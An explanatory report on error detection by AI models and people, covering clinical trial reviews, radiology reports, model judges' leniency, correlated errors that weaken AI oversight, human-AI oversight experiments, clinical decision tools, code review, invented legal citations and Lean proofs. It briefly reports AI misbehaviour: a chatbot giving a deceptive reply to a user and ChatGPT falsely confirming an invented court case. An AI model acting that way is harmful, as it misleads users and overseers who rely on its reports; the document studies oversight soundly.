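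The largest reported lead of models over human reviewers comes from medicine. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted a medRxiv preprint that tested whether 15 models could find methodological errors in clinical trial papers. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that the models caught an average of 53% to 99% of the errors, compared with about 27% for human reviewers. The models took an average of 1.4 to 16.3 minutes per paper.

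Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the models found 53% to 96% of the errors planted in papers from the earlier experiment with people. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finding 96% of those errors and up to 99% in a newer set of papers.

The human results come from Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They recruited 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of training or to none. Over several months, the reviewers received three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, 418 to 522 reviewers assessed each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to about 3 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%. This is slightly higher than the 27% figure, which presumably also covers the minor errors.

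The reviewers were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study, so they may have taken less care than usual. A reviewer's job is also to advise an editor, and a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list the other errors. Journals usually use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each found 27% of the errors independently, together they would find 61%, more than the weakest model in Rust's study did. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

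None of this nearly closes the gap with the best models. Models have also improved quickly at this task. As recently as November 2025, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested how well models could check trials against the standard reporting guidelines, and concluded that they could not reliably detect omissions or methodological flaws.

#### Did the models remember the answers?

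The *BMJ* published the test papers and a description of the errors online, so models may have been trained on both. Rust's team therefore added the second set, which consisted of randomised trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 did slightly better on this set, which suggests that its results did not come simply from having seen the old papers in training. But a model trained on the list of 14 types could still use it to find errors in new papers. A stricter test would use new types of error as well as new papers.

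#### Who scored the reviews?

Two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, compared each review with a fixed list of the errors, without seeing which model had written the review. Anthropic made both scorers and the model that did best. A fixed list leaves less room for favouritism than an open question about quality, but a lenient scorer can still accept a vague complaint as a match.

In Zhang and Abernethy's study, the measured rate of error detection depended heavily on which model scored the reviews. o3 appeared to find the known error in 80% of papers when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its reviews, but in only 50% when o3 scored them. In one case, a reviewer had reported a missing factor in an unnumbered equation, while the author had admitted an error in equation 13. Gemini rated it "extremely likely" that these were the same equation.

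If Rust's scorers were equally lenient, a catch rate of 96% might really be about 60%, still more than twice the human rate. People could score a sample of the reviews, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, to show how much leniency matters.

#### How many complaints were mistaken?

A catch rate doesn't measure how many sound methods a reviewer also criticised. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four models reviewed 200 articles that leading journals had published that year. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 76% of the 800 reviews. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles. Another did so for all of them, so an editor would learn nothing from its recommendations.

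Some of these recommendations were justified, since published papers contain real flaws and journals often ask for major revisions before they accept a good paper. The wide disagreement between the models is better evidence that some of their recommendations were unreliable.

Hamroun also planted one flaw in each article, and the models found only 17% to 60.5% of them, far below the results in Rust's study. Two of the four models were open models, which may be weaker, and a single flaw in an otherwise sound paper may be harder to spot than one of 14. The flaws were also specific to each field, whereas Rust's 14 types are mostly standard weaknesses of trials. The 99% catch rate should not be expected to hold for other kinds of paper.

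Readers' preferences are a poor substitute for counting errors, because a long, constructive and well-organised review can win a comparison even if some of its complaints are wrong. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors and an AI judge both usually preferred the AI reviews. King and Worthington also cite two comparisons from 2026 with opposite results. Human reviewers raised more detailed points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, while two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

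### Errors in the text of radiology reports

A radiologist's report can contradict itself, for instance by placing a fracture in the left arm in one paragraph and the right arm in another. A reviewer can find such errors without interpreting the scan, so this task is easier than finding flaws in a trial.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds*, describes a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that used 95,582 reports on X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Human annotators found at least one internal error in 4.6% of them. The open model Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors and passed 99% of the others.

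The reviewing model's F1 score of 0.94 implies that about 90% of its flags were correct, so it would have raised roughly 500 false alarms in the whole set. That is manageable, and some of those flags may have been real errors that the annotators missed.

On a smaller and harder set, Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, while radiologists with three to ten years of experience did so for 45% to 67%. Qwen3 took six seconds per report, and the radiologists took about a minute. At a second hospital, the average of Qwen3's catch rate and its rate of passing correct reports was 94%, so its performance did not depend heavily on one hospital's writing style.

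The check covers only the text, so if a radiologist overlooks a tumour and writes a consistent report describing a healthy lung, Qwen3 will pass it. Qwen3 did better on plain factual errors than on errors of interpretation, much as people who check spreadsheets catch more typing slips than wrong formulas.

### Blind spots that models share

Reviewers add the most when they miss different things, and shared errors quickly reduce the benefit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

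Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, so choosing a reviewer from another company can help somewhat. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

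Ghafouri's six judges came from two American companies and a Chinese one, yet combining them raised discrimination only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single judge. The average judge caught 84% of the errors, and a majority (at least four of the six) flagged 87%. If each judge had caught 84% and missed errors independently, a majority would have flagged about 94%.

Majority voting caught only 35% of misreported clinical values, while the average judge caught 49%, because most of the judges missed the same ones.

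Adding a different kind of check helped much more than adding judges. Ghafouri also wrote a program that checked each run against fixed rules and the full hospital record:

| Planted error | Caught by the program | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 100% | 85% |
| Action falsely reported as done | 100% | 90% |
| Misreported clinical value | 70% | 35% |
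| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| All errors, including two types not shown | 71% | 87% |

Together, the program and the judges caught 97% of the errors, and the rest were all misreported values. The program alone caught fewer errors than the judges did, but it caught about three quarters of the ones the judges missed.

The 97% figure probably overstates how well the combination works. Ghafouri used only runs that passed the program's rules as examples of correct work, so the program could not raise a false alarm in this test. In ordinary use, its rules would sometimes reject a sensible decision that their author had not foreseen.

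### Whether corrections bring new errors

Finding an error is useful only if someone can fix it without causing another. Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 clinical cases in which physicians had rated an AI system's first error. From the same point in each case, the system received either just an instruction to reconsider or a correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

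| Outcome | After a bare rejection | After a detailed correction |
|---|---|---|
| The system fixed the original error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| A new, potentially unsafe decision followed | 19.7% | 30.2% |
| The system returned to defensible decisions | 15.0% | 56.0% |

The detailed correction was clearly better on balance. For every 100 errors, it led to about 49 more repairs, but also to about ten more cases with a new risk. Some of the new risks would probably have arisen anyway, because the system had further decisions to make as the patient's case continued. That is less likely to explain the extra ten, since both groups continued from the same points.

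A system can correct a faulty detail but keep a conclusion that depended on it. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, saw this in a very small test of the free version of ChatGPT. The model had to assess a chemistry student's results, into which Lavinda had introduced an error of scale. It missed the error at first and worked out which ingredient would run out first. When told that a teaching assistant had found something wrong, it recognised the faulty unit but kept its original conclusion about the ingredient, which was wrong at the corrected scale.

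## Experiments in which a person decides with a model's help

Even where a model drafts or reviews the work, a person often makes the final decision. The two can catch each other's mistakes only if they make different ones and the person overrules the model when it is wrong. In a large experiment with online workers, people made different mistakes from the models, but in the cases the models got wrong, people were right far less often when they had a model's help. Studies of clinicians and radiologists, by contrast, report fewer errors with a model's help.

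### People and models get different questions wrong

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight datasets and mostly resembled the work of overseeing an AI system. Some asked whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and others tested factual knowledge. At least three people answered each question without help, and two further groups of three answered it with different kinds of help. The most common answer in each group counted as that group's answer.

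Unaided committees were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0% (65.3% + 12.7%). Both were wrong on the other 22%.

The errors of Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the committees' errors and a model's. A correlation of 0 would mean no more overlap than chance. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the committees overall, but the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, so a less accurate checker can be more useful if it makes different mistakes.

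On clearly specified household robot tasks, the human committees were more cautious than Sonnet. They correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have allowed, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that they would have allowed. But they also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that they accepted.

### How corrections disappear while accuracy stays level

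One group of raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The answers were in random order, and the raters could not see which one Sonnet favoured. The other group worked with Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions, compared with 62.5% without help. But the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those that Gemini got wrong.

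Scaling the Sonnet results to 1,000 questions shows how both things can be true:

| | Committee right, without help | Committee right, with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 653 questions that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| 347 questions that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 questions | 625 | 617 |

The suggestions moved people towards Sonnet's answers. People gained 48 right answers where Sonnet was right and lost 56 where it was wrong, so their total barely changed. But the gains only duplicated answers Sonnet already had right, while the losses left mistakes that nobody else would have corrected. As a result, someone who always knew whether to trust the person or Sonnet could reach only about 72%, down from 78%. With Gemini, people gained more right answers than they lost, but the number of its mistakes they corrected still fell, from about 132 per 1,000 questions to 80.

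Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the questions about deception, when Sonnet's favoured answer was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, raters who picked an answer from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. On questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, the figure was 16%. Both kinds of question have only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time. Since the raters could not see Sonnet's ranking, the reasons it gave presumably persuaded them.

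In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group. The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which assumed that the user was male. When the user asked about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive. Sonnet's main suggestion was that the reply was truthful. Its list also included the opposite view, but two of the three aided raters called the reply honest.

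A model's help can also mislead people when the model has the right answer. Gemini, working alone, correctly identified a Danish film director, Nicolas Winding Refn, from a chain of birth years. But raters who worked through Gemini's smaller questions started from different facts that it had filled in, and they named three different directors, all wrong.

Some of the advice was also worse than the answers Shi and colleagues compared it with. Sonnet could search the web when it answered the factual questions itself, but not when it advised people. Its suggestions lowered the committees' accuracy by 26 points on one set of the factual questions, but both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently.

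### Letting a program choose whom to trust

If a model's advice makes people's answers less independent, the person and the model can instead answer separately and a program can choose between their answers. Shi and colleagues tried this with several confidence measures and rules, such as using the person's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold.

Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, the program's best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources on its own. This is a demanding standard, because nobody would know in advance which source was better on a new dataset. When Shi and colleagues pooled all the questions they had kept for testing, the best rule raised Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 68.0%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 79.1%.

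Confidence is a weak guide to who is right. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the human raters was an even weaker guide, at 64%. Models could also be consistently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, one rule discarded 39 correct human refusals because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times. Another rule always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

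### How far these results reach

Shi and colleagues accepted a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70% on a sample of it, because a nearly perfect model leaves people little to correct. The error rates therefore don't measure performance on ordinary work, and the possible gain of about 13 points is probably much larger than most users could get. If a model is right 98% of the time, correcting every error adds only two points.

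The raters were crowd workers from Prolific, who were paid $15 for about an hour's work. People with more knowledge of a subject, or more at stake, might be harder to sway.

Shi and colleagues also do not treat the comparison as causal. They collected the aided and unaided answers in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Some groups were small, with only 11 unaided raters for all 640 robot questions. Still, differences in ability between the groups would not easily explain the results. A more able unaided group should have done better on every kind of question, but the unaided raters did better where the model was wrong and worse where it was right, which is what we would expect if the aided raters deferred to the model.

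Each kind of help used only one model, so the experiment cannot show whether suggested answers or smaller questions are the safer design.

### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

At Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a one-year internship. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks these clinicians' decisions during the visit.

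Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means the model found no problem. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision or keep it.

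Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered almost 40,000 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool, or even that the tool existed. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. The approximate error rates below follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report:

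| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 36% | 32% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 55% | 48% | 13% |

The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18, but most of the errors remained. The physicians who scored the visits saw only the written record, so a clinician who asked the right question but did not write down the answer could receive a poor score. Part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from better note-taking. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

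In the first month, these clinicians left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues for whom the tool ran invisibly, although Penda considered the warnings generally sound. This was the opposite of the problem Shi and colleagues' raters had. Penda responded by coaching clinicians, having a respected colleague at each clinic promote the tool, and giving clinicians reports that compared them with their peers. The share of warnings left unresolved then fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew. The reported reductions in errors therefore result from the tool and the management campaign together.

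The share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so clinicians may also have learned from the tool.

### Fewer errors, but no measurable change in patients' health

In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

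In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later trial designed to measure patients' outcomes, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without, according to ReachMD, but the difference was not significant. Yet epocrates reports that reviewers who did not know which group a record came from again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool. Experts also judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts to be safe and appropriate.

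The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. If the patients were split evenly and their outcomes were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates would run from about 0.4 percentage points lower with the tool to 0.8 points higher. A 13% reduction in failures, equal to the reduction in treatment errors in the earlier study, would be less than 0.3 points, which is within that interval.

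Two weeks is also too short for some errors to do visible harm. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits the tool with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Without the referral, such a child might well have seemed fine two weeks later. Many other patients in primary care recover regardless of what the clinician prescribes. There is good evidence that decisions improved, but it is still unknown whether this made patients healthier.

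### Radiology reports that start as an AI draft

First Read, a radiology model made by Aidoc, interprets a scan and drafts a report that a radiologist then works from. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports preliminary results that Aidoc released on 30 November, based on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays.

Specialist radiologists reviewed the finished reports without knowing which ones had started as AI drafts. They rated their agreement on a scale adapted from RADPEER, a system that radiologists use to review one another's work. An error here is a disagreement that the reviewing radiologist considered likely to matter to the patient. On CT scans, the error rate was 4.4% without First Read and 2.4% with it. On chest X-rays, it was 4.8% without and 3.3% with.

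These reductions are large, but the figures come from Aidoc, which sells the tool. Unless Aidoc assigned cases at random, easier scans or more careful radiologists could account for some of the difference. The reviewers could also be wrong and might miss the same things as the draft. A follow-up scan or biopsy would be a better standard for the cases that have one.

*GenAI Boosts Radiology Reporting Efficiency* also found no change in quality, but it used a much cruder measure, the share of reports that radiologists later amended. AI drafts saved more than 63 hours of documentation in one hospital system. Radiologists amended 0.14% of the reports that began as drafts, compared with 0.13% of reports before the drafts were introduced. That is reassuring about gross errors, but amendments reflect only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Aidoc's reviewers disagreed with the original chest X-ray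 reports at more than 30 times this rate, so most errors probably never lead to an amendment.

The format of a report can also affect performance. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* describes a 2026 study that compared free text, a structured template and a template filled in by AI. The structured template made radiologists more efficient by directing their attention to the image, and the AI-filled version improved their diagnostic accuracy. Comparing only the AI-filled template with free text would not have separated the effect of the template from the effect of the AI.

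### Why help seemed to work better for professionals

Much of the difference may come from how often the model was right. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet's suggestions raised the committees' accuracy by 7.3 points on questions Sonnet got right and lowered it by 16.1 points on questions it got wrong. These effects cancel out if the model is right on about 69% of questions. Sonnet was right on 65%, so overall accuracy fell slightly. If suggestions had the same effects on work that the model gets right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise by about five points, even though people would still let through more of the model's errors.

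The results from Nairobi and from Aidoc do not show that professionals resist wrong advice, because one would expect the overall error rate to fall even if clinicians deferred to a model that was usually right. To find out whether clinicians catch the model's mistakes, researchers would have to score the cases with wrong advice separately, as Shi and colleagues did.

Expertise should help, since a clinician can examine the patient again and a radiologist can look at the scan, but it doesn't protect completely. Shi and colleagues cite 1990s research on cockpit automation, part of a literature in which operators abandoned their own correct judgement for an automated recommendation. Professionals can also make the opposite mistake, as the Kenyan clinicians did early on by habitually ignoring sound warnings.

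#### Answering before seeing the advice

The experiments also differed in when people saw the model's output. Shi and colleagues' raters saw the model's suggestions before they answered. Clinical officers at Penda had to write down a diagnosis before the tool could comment on it, so they had already made an independent judgement.

Penda found that the comment must not come too late either. In an early version, the tool checked the record only when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. The final version therefore comments after the clinician decides but, ideally, before the patient hears the decision.

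Neither study varied whether the person or the model answered first, so neither can show how much the order matters. Shi and colleagues suggest testing designs that ask for the person's answer first, based on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think for themselves reduced their overreliance on AI. But radiologists who used First Read started from a draft and still had fewer disagreements with reviewers, so answering first does not seem to be necessary for an overall improvement.

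#### Drafting, objecting or supplying evidence

A model that only flags possible errors in a person's work can do less damage than one that writes the first draft. If AI Consult misses a problem, the clinician's decision stands, as it would have without the tool. But a radiologist whose drafting tool misses a tumour starts from a report that describes a healthy lung and has to notice what is missing. A draft can also save more time and include findings the radiologist would have missed, so the better choice depends on how accurate the model is and how carefully people read its drafts.

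A model can also supply evidence without giving an answer. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, who showed some raters search results and evidence but withheld the model's verdict. These raters relied on the help more appropriately and did not over-rely on it, as people did when they saw the verdict. Reading evidence takes time, though, and in Shi and colleagues' experiment, some kinds of help made raters much slower without making them more accurate.

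## Error records from software, medicine, law and mathematics

Records from real use include errors that no researcher would have thought to plant. But they leave out errors that nobody noticed, and they seldom include a comparable group that worked without the AI or without the check.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper about institutions that receive more and more AI-written documents, gives a formula for unnoticed errors. If V documents arrive, each has a probability p of containing an error, and reviewers detect a share d of the errors, the institution catches V × p × d errors and misses V × p × (1 − d). For example, if an office receives 1,000 documents a year, 5% contain an error, and reviewers catch 60% of those, the office records 30 errors and misses 20. If the number of documents doubles and the hurried reviewers catch only 30% of the errors, the office still records 30 but misses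 70.

Records occasionally provide a rough substitute for a control group. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### AI reviewers in everyday programming

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before accepting. AI reviewers now comment on many of these requests. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), OpenAI reported that programmers changed their code after 53% of its AI reviewer's comments on code written by people. The figure was 46% for code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's own agent.

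Anthropic published a different measure when it launched an AI reviewer in March 2026, reporting that its engineers had marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. The two figures are for different tools, but they also show how much the choice of measure matters. Engineers may simply ignore comments they think are mistaken, so the share marked incorrect is probably lower than the true share. The share acted on may understate accuracy, because authors may ignore comments that are correct but trivial, or overstate it, because some authors may make needless changes just to satisfy the reviewer.

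In *Automated Code Review in Practice*, Cihan and colleagues (2024) studied an AI code reviewer at the appliance maker Beko. Programmers resolved 74% of its comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from just under six hours to more than eight. The study had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the reviewer caused.

None of these figures includes the defects that the reviewer missed. OpenAI tuned its reviewer to make fewer mistaken comments, even though it would then miss some real bugs, because programmers stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. A company could estimate the share of bugs its reviewer catches by tracing each bug that users later reported to the pull request that introduced it and checking whether the reviewer had flagged it. This would still leave out bugs that nobody had reported yet.

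### What software tests catch and miss

A software test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are very good at catching changes that break working code, because they are easy to repeat after every edit. But testing a delivery-charge calculator on parcels of 1, 5 and 10 kilograms will not reveal that it returns a negative charge for a parcel of 0 kilograms.

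Testing a program on every possible input is seldom possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, which would take more than 500 years to test at a billion per second.

Tests can also encode the wrong requirement. If a model misunderstands what the customer wants and writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass every test and still be wrong. This is another case of correlated errors, and a reason to have somebody else write at least some of the tests.

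Code can also have faults that tests rarely measure. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The code passed the projects' own tests about 38% of the time, but METR judged that none of it was ready to merge. Typical problems included missing documentation, too few new tests and code that would be hard to maintain. Current models program much better, but code that passes its tests may still be unfit to use.

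Unlike tests, a formal proof can cover every possible input, but only for the properties that somebody specified. A search for bugs in one program with proofs of correctness found none in the proved code and two outside it. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, and nobody had specified that this should be impossible. The other was a memory error in underlying software that the proofs assumed to be correct.

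### Notes from medical consultations

The best-known error figures for AI-written medical notes come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025). The researchers used GPT-4, an older model, to write 450 notes from consultation transcripts, with 18 combinations of instructions and procedures. Clinicians then checked the notes sentence by sentence. The notes were produced for a test rather than in routine use, but few clinics check notes so thoroughly.

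| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sentences in the notes | Sentences in the transcripts |
| Sentences with the error | 191 of 12,999 (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 (3.45%) |
| Share of these that were "major" | 44% | 17% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |

A major error was one that could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. Omissions were about nine times as common as inventions per note. The omission percentage is only a little more than twice the invention percentage because the two have different denominators. The clinician who signs a note is also less likely to notice an omission, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

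Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes written by people averaged at least one error and four omissions. By that standard, the model's notes were at least as good, and the best instructions reduced major errors further. But the notes covered different consultations, and different people counted the errors and may have disagreed about what a note should include. A fairer comparison would have clinicians and a model write notes on the same consultations and have the same reviewers check them.

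The main evidence of an error in routine use is a later correction, but most errors are probably never corrected, as with the radiology reports in the previous section.

### Invented cases in court

Court records show more clearly how an error gets past several people. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief that cited non-existent decisions. A colleague signed the brief without reading the cases. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions was real, it replied yes. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Neither ChatGPT's check of its own output nor the colleague's review caught the error, which a search of a legal database would have exposed in minutes.

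In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two non-existent cases. When the wife appealed, the lawyer defended the order with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were either invented or irrelevant. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that AI had produced the citations but did not establish this, so records of "AI errors" can include some that people made without AI.

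The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions involving citations invented by AI, which had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025. The list can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers prepared with AI. It also omits invented citations that neither the judge nor the opponent checked, and those in disputes that ended before a judge wrote about them. The list could grow because models are inventing more cases, more lawyers are using AI, or judges are checking more carefully.

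The number of accepted academic papers is known, so their errors can be expressed as an approximate rate. Naito cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, an AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented. All of them had passed peer review. The estimate leaves out papers with a single invented reference, and it may include some whose references were real but had badly garbled details.

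Invented citations are among the easiest errors to check for, since a program can look up whether the source exists. Citations of real cases that do not support the lawyer's claim are harder to spot, so many probably go unrecorded.

### The 722 manuscripts and the three withdrawals

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. The manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

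The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that OpenAI revised another 14. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others clarified assumptions or updated a citation.

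The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the manuscripts, or 2.4% when combined with the revisions. Neither figure is an error rate for the model. OpenAI withdraws a paper only if it cannot fix the error, so the first figure leaves out errors it fixed. More importantly, both figures leave out errors that nobody had found, and one day is very little time for specialists to read hundreds of papers.

About 55% of the manuscripts, or roughly 400, came without code that a computer could use to check a proof. If 5% of those had a fatal error, 20 would be faulty. If specialists had read a tenth of them closely enough to notice, we would expect about two to have come to light. Three withdrawals would therefore be unsurprising even if the true error rate were more than ten times the withdrawal rate. They would also be unsurprising if nearly all the manuscripts were correct and readers had been very thorough.

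The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that people don't have enough attention to vet so many papers. They see proof as a social process, in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it, and they call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. The shortage of readers is a good reason to distrust the low number of withdrawals, but a weaker objection to the manuscripts with proofs that a computer can check in full.

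### What a proof checker guarantees

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof has to include the steps that a written proof leaves for an expert to fill in, or cite a theorem that already has a formal proof. Lean, the most popular language among mathematicians for writing formal proofs, has a library of nearly 300,000 formally proved theorems.

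Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. The result does not depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on how many attempts failed first. This makes the kernel an unusually good check on AI. A persuasive explanation has no effect on it, and it should reject a proof if a sign error breaks the argument.

Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work, according to Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents had produced in 11 days.

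A formal proof is evidence only once somebody has run the checker on it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, describes the blogger's attempt to check Anthropic's proof. The 13 million lines of code exhausted the computer's memory, and the blogger declined to vouch for the result until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

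The person running Lean must also confirm that the proof is complete. Lean lets authors mark an unproved step with the word "sorry" or introduce a new assumption as an axiom. A program can list these gaps automatically. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports hundreds of automatic tests for unproved steps and extra axioms, and its main theorem relies only on three standard axioms of classical mathematics.

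### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement is the one the mathematician intended. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A careless formal version would be that the equation has no solutions in natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

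People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, and the theorem would be trivially true. Lean would accept the proof even though the intended theorem remained unproved.

Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the headline result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, so these are mostly gaps in coverage, not false claims. Still, readers cannot assume that a paper's main result has been checked because the paper comes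 with Lean code.

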